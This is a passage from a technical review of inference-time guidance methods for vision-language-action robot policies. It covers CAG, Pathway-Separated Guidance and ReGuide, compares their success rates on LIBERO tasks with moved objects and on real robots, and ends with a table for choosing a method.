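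| Demonstrations per alternative task | Successes without CAG | Successes with CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Adding a second demonstration of each task raised successes from 8 to 22, while CAG alone raised them from 8 to 20. The two also work well together. If more demonstrations can be recorded, a few of the neglected tasks are therefore worth trying first.

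Both versions of CAG increase the time per action chunk from 80 to about 130 milliseconds. The vision-only policy also nearly doubles memory use, from 8.5 to 16.5 GB, and took about an hour to train on the real-robot data with eight H100 GPUs.

On the real robot, CAG did not harm performance on ordinary tasks, where successes rose from 48 to 52 out of 60. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues got the reference by removing the text from the same policy's input. The success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ then fell from 96.7% to 87.7% on the original LIBERO tasks, and from 70% to 8% on one task in the Long suite. The real robot may have done better because its reference was different, but nobody has compared the two versions on the same ordinary tasks.

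### When the instruction brings back an old location

CAG relies on the instruction moving the action in the right direction. If the policy has learned an instruction shortcut, the instruction may move the action in the wrong direction. Suppose the butter has moved, and the policy would go 1 cm toward the butter's old place without the instruction and 3 cm with the instruction. With $\omega=2$, CAG sends the gripper $1+2(3-1)=5$ cm toward the old place.

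Zhang and colleagues observed this after swapping the positions of a can of alphabet soup and the butter. $\pi_{0.5}$ reached for the soup in 21 of 50 trials without CAG, but in only 5 with it. In most of the other CAG trials, it grasped the butter, which was in the soup's old place. With the orange juice, CAG raised the number from 14 to 47. Whether CAG helps with a moved object therefore depends on which effect of the instruction is stronger for that object.

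### Pathway-Separated Guidance

Zhang and colleagues used their attention-blocking results for $\pi_{0.5}$ to design Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG). PSG amplifies the effect of the grounding pathway, which runs through the image tokens, and subtracts the effect of the direct pathway, which seems to carry the memorized place.

PSG works on the velocity $v$, the direction in which a flow-matching policy changes its noisy action chunk at each step. It computes $v$ three times from the same noisy chunk: normally, with the fixed camera's image tokens unable to read the object names ($v_{\text{no name}}$), and with the action tokens unable to read the instruction ($v_{\text{no direct}}$). The differences measure the two effects:

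$$v_g=v-v_{\text{no name}},\qquad v_d=v-v_{\text{no direct}},\qquad \tilde v=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d.$$

The policy then follows $\tilde v$ instead of $v$, except that PSG leaves the gripper's opening and closing unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use $a=5$ and $b=1$. With $b=1$, PSG removes the whole direct effect.

This method and CAG can change the velocity in opposite directions. Suppose that, with velocity measured toward the butter's old place, $v=2$, $v_{\text{no name}}=2.5$ and $v_{\text{no direct}}=0.5$. Then $v_g=-0.5$ and $v_d=1.5$, so $\tilde v=2-2.5-1.5=-2$, which points away from the old place. If the velocity without any instruction is 1, CAG's formula with $\omega=1.5$ gives 2.5, which points toward the old place more strongly than $v$ does.

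The next table compares the methods on $\pi_{0.5}$, using LIBERO-PRO scenes with moved objects and 500 trials per suite. All figures are percentages. "Reached" means the first grasp, or the first contact in tasks without a grasp, was at the requested object. This is stricter than the grounding rate, which counts any touch. CAG again uses the same policy without its text.

| Test | $\pi_{0.5}$: reached | CAG: reached | PSG: reached | $\pi_{0.5}$: success | CAG: success | PSG: success |
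|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects, Object suite | 22.0 | 26.6 | 52.6 | 16.6 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Moved objects, Goal suite | 75.8 | 66.8 | 87.0 | 33.2 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Moved objects, Spatial suite | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 45.2 | 45.8 | 52.4 |
| Original LIBERO tasks | – | – | – | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |

PSG more than doubled success on the Object suite, but that result includes some of the trials used to choose $a$ and $b$. On trials that shared neither a task nor a starting arrangement with those, reaching rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and success from 13.9% to 28.2%, a smaller but still large gain. The exact value of $a$ matters little. In a test with 200 trials, values from 1 to 8 gave between 98 and 107 reaches, compared with 42 without guidance.

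The results behind the average differ widely between objects. PSG raised reaches for the milk from 0 to 46 out of 50, but reaches for the BBQ sauce, the ketchup and the salad dressing stayed at zero. $\pi_{0.5}$ seems unable to locate the BBQ sauce, so PSG has no reliable signal to amplify. $\pi_0$ has this problem with objects in general. With PSG, it reached the moved object in only 6 of 500 trials and completed none of the tasks.

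PSG has less of an advantage for new requests in familiar scenes. On three of the four LIBERO-CF suites, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 12.3% of trials without guidance, 17.9% with CAG and 18.2% with PSG. CAG with a vision-only policy did about as well, at 19.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested RSS, a method from *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* that fine-tunes the policy and then amplifies the whole instruction, much as CAG does. RSS reached 78.8% of the moved objects in the Object suite, well above PSG. Amplifying the whole instruction can therefore work for moved objects if fine-tuning has first changed how the policy uses language. RSS scored 66.8% on the Goal suite, lower than PSG.

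PSG lowered success on the original tasks by 1.5 points, which is about 2.4 standard errors if the trials are independent. It also needs more computation, because the action expert runs 30 times per chunk instead of 10 and the network processes the images and instruction twice. A prediction takes about 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.16 for $\pi_{0.5}$ alone and 0.24 with CAG.

### Supplying the target's location

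When a policy can't locate the right object, another program can locate it instead. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present such a method, Referential Guidance (ReGuide), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*. It is based on their observation that policies often go to the wrong place but can still grasp the right object if they start near it.

ReGuide works in four steps:

1. A separate module identifies the object and destination in the instruction and supplies their positions.
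2. ReGuide adds up the movements in the policy's planned chunk to predict where the gripper will end up. It steps in if the gripper is heading for another object or making no progress.
3. It moves the gripper to a position and angle from which the training demonstrations approached that type of object, at no more than the speeds in those demonstrations.
4. It discards the old chunk and lets the policy continue from a new camera image.

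The same procedure guides the held object to its destination. For an unfamiliar object, ReGuide uses the demonstrations of the training object with the most similar shape.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 variations of LIBERO tasks. Each changed the destination, the target or the scene, or introduced an unfamiliar object. The table shows success rates in percent, with ReGuide receiving exact positions from the simulator.

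| Policy | Changed tasks | Ten original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 39.0 | 94.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with CAG | 41.4 | 81.4 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with ReGuide | 94.5 | 94.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14.0 | 97.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with ReGuide | 70.8 | 96.8 |

CAG raised success by 12.5 points when the destination changed and by 10 when the target changed, but lowered success when the scene changed or the object was unfamiliar. ReGuide's success rate fell from 94.5% to 87.5% when it used positions estimated from camera images instead of positions from the simulator. On a real xArm6, with new combinations or unfamiliar objects, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 15 of 100 trials on its own and 90 of 100 with ReGuide. In these trials, ReGuide got the positions from an object detector, a depth camera and the measured sizes of the objects.

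These results don't show that the policy follows instructions better, because ReGuide chooses the target for it. Success still depends heavily on the policy's own actions, though. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues replaced its actions after the first handover with a fixed routine that lowered and closed the gripper, success fell from 94.5% to 38.1%. ReGuide also limits the policy's movements after the handover and sometimes finishes the release itself. Without these two additions, success was 84.6%.

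Three other methods from 2026 also rely on outside models, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe them. When the robot stalls, Affordance Field Intervention uses a planning model, a segmentation model, depth information and a motion planner to move it to a better position. VLS steers the policy's denoising steps with an external model that scores or predicts the outcome. In Harness VLA, a language-model agent with a memory positions the robot before the policy acts. In a small comparison with one trial per task, Harness VLA completed 18 of 26 tasks and ReGuide completed 23. Harness VLA's planner typically took 6.1 seconds to respond, and its calls to GPT-5.5 cost an average of $1.84 per trial.

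### Choosing a method

A tester can narrow the choice of remedy by moving the named object and by naming another object in the same scene, the two tests that distinguish a scene shortcut from an instruction shortcut. The tester should then compare the policy's predicted movements with and without the instruction. If the difference points toward the requested object, amplifying that difference is likely to help.

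| Diagnosis | Policy | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Scene shortcut, but the instruction shifts the movement toward the requested object | Any policy that outputs continuous actions | CAG, preferably with a vision-only policy |
| Scene shortcut, and the instruction barely changes the movement | For example OpenVLA-OFT | ReGuide or another source of the target's location |
| Instruction shortcut, but the policy locates the named object in the image | A flow-matching policy such as $\pi_{0.5}$ | PSG |
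| Instruction shortcut, and the policy doesn't locate the object | For example $\pi_0$ | ReGuide or another source of the target's location |
| Right object, but the motion fails | Any | More demonstrations of the movement |

PSG doesn't work with every architecture. It has to block attention inside the network, whereas CAG needs only the policy's outputs. PSG also requires image tokens that can attend to the instruction. This rules out models in which the image comes first and each token can attend only to earlier tokens, because their image tokens contain no information from the instruction.

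The table is only a starting point, because Zhang and colleagues tested PSG on two policies, both in simulation. None of the three papers tests a camera angle or background as the only spurious cue, so a team with that problem should run its own crossed trials. ReGuide needs the training demonstrations and reliable object positions, and those positions may be hard to get for cloth, liquids or hidden objects.

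### Touching the object and finishing the task

Guidance can bring the gripper to the right object without the robot completing the task. Apart from the occasional trial that recovers from a wrong first grasp,

$$P(\text{success})\approx P(\text{reach})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{reach}).$$

In the Goal suite with moved objects, PSG reached the target in 87% of trials, and 46% of those ended in success. If better guidance reached the target in every trial but the same share of those succeeded, the success rate would still be only 46%. PSG doesn't seem to cause the failures after reaching the target, because $\pi_{0.5}$ without guidance completed 44% of the tasks in which it reached the target.

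Even an idealized version of PSG improved reaching much more than task success. For objects in the Goal scene that had moved more than 30 cm, Zhang and colleagues replaced the grounding effect with a push toward the object's true position. This raised reaching from 50% to 81%, but success only from 13% to 18%. In the Object suite's orange juice task, the policy with ordinary PSG reached the target in all 50 trials but completed the task in only 7.

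The same gap appears on real robots. With CAG, the robot in *When Vision Overrides Language* reached for a requested can of Pringles in all ten trials but picked it up in only four. Its training data contained just one demonstration of that task, so it had little training on the grasp.

A policy can also fall back on a shortcut after the grasp, carrying the right object to the usual destination instead of the instructed one. The tester should therefore record separately whether the robot reached the object, lifted it, brought it to the right destination and released it there. If most failures come after a correct grasp, stronger guidance toward the object won't help much.

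Even with the same guidance, success also depends on the policy's own skill. In ReGuide's tests with a moka pot, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, while OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 each succeeded in 2. Most of those two policies' remaining failures came after ReGuide had handed back control.
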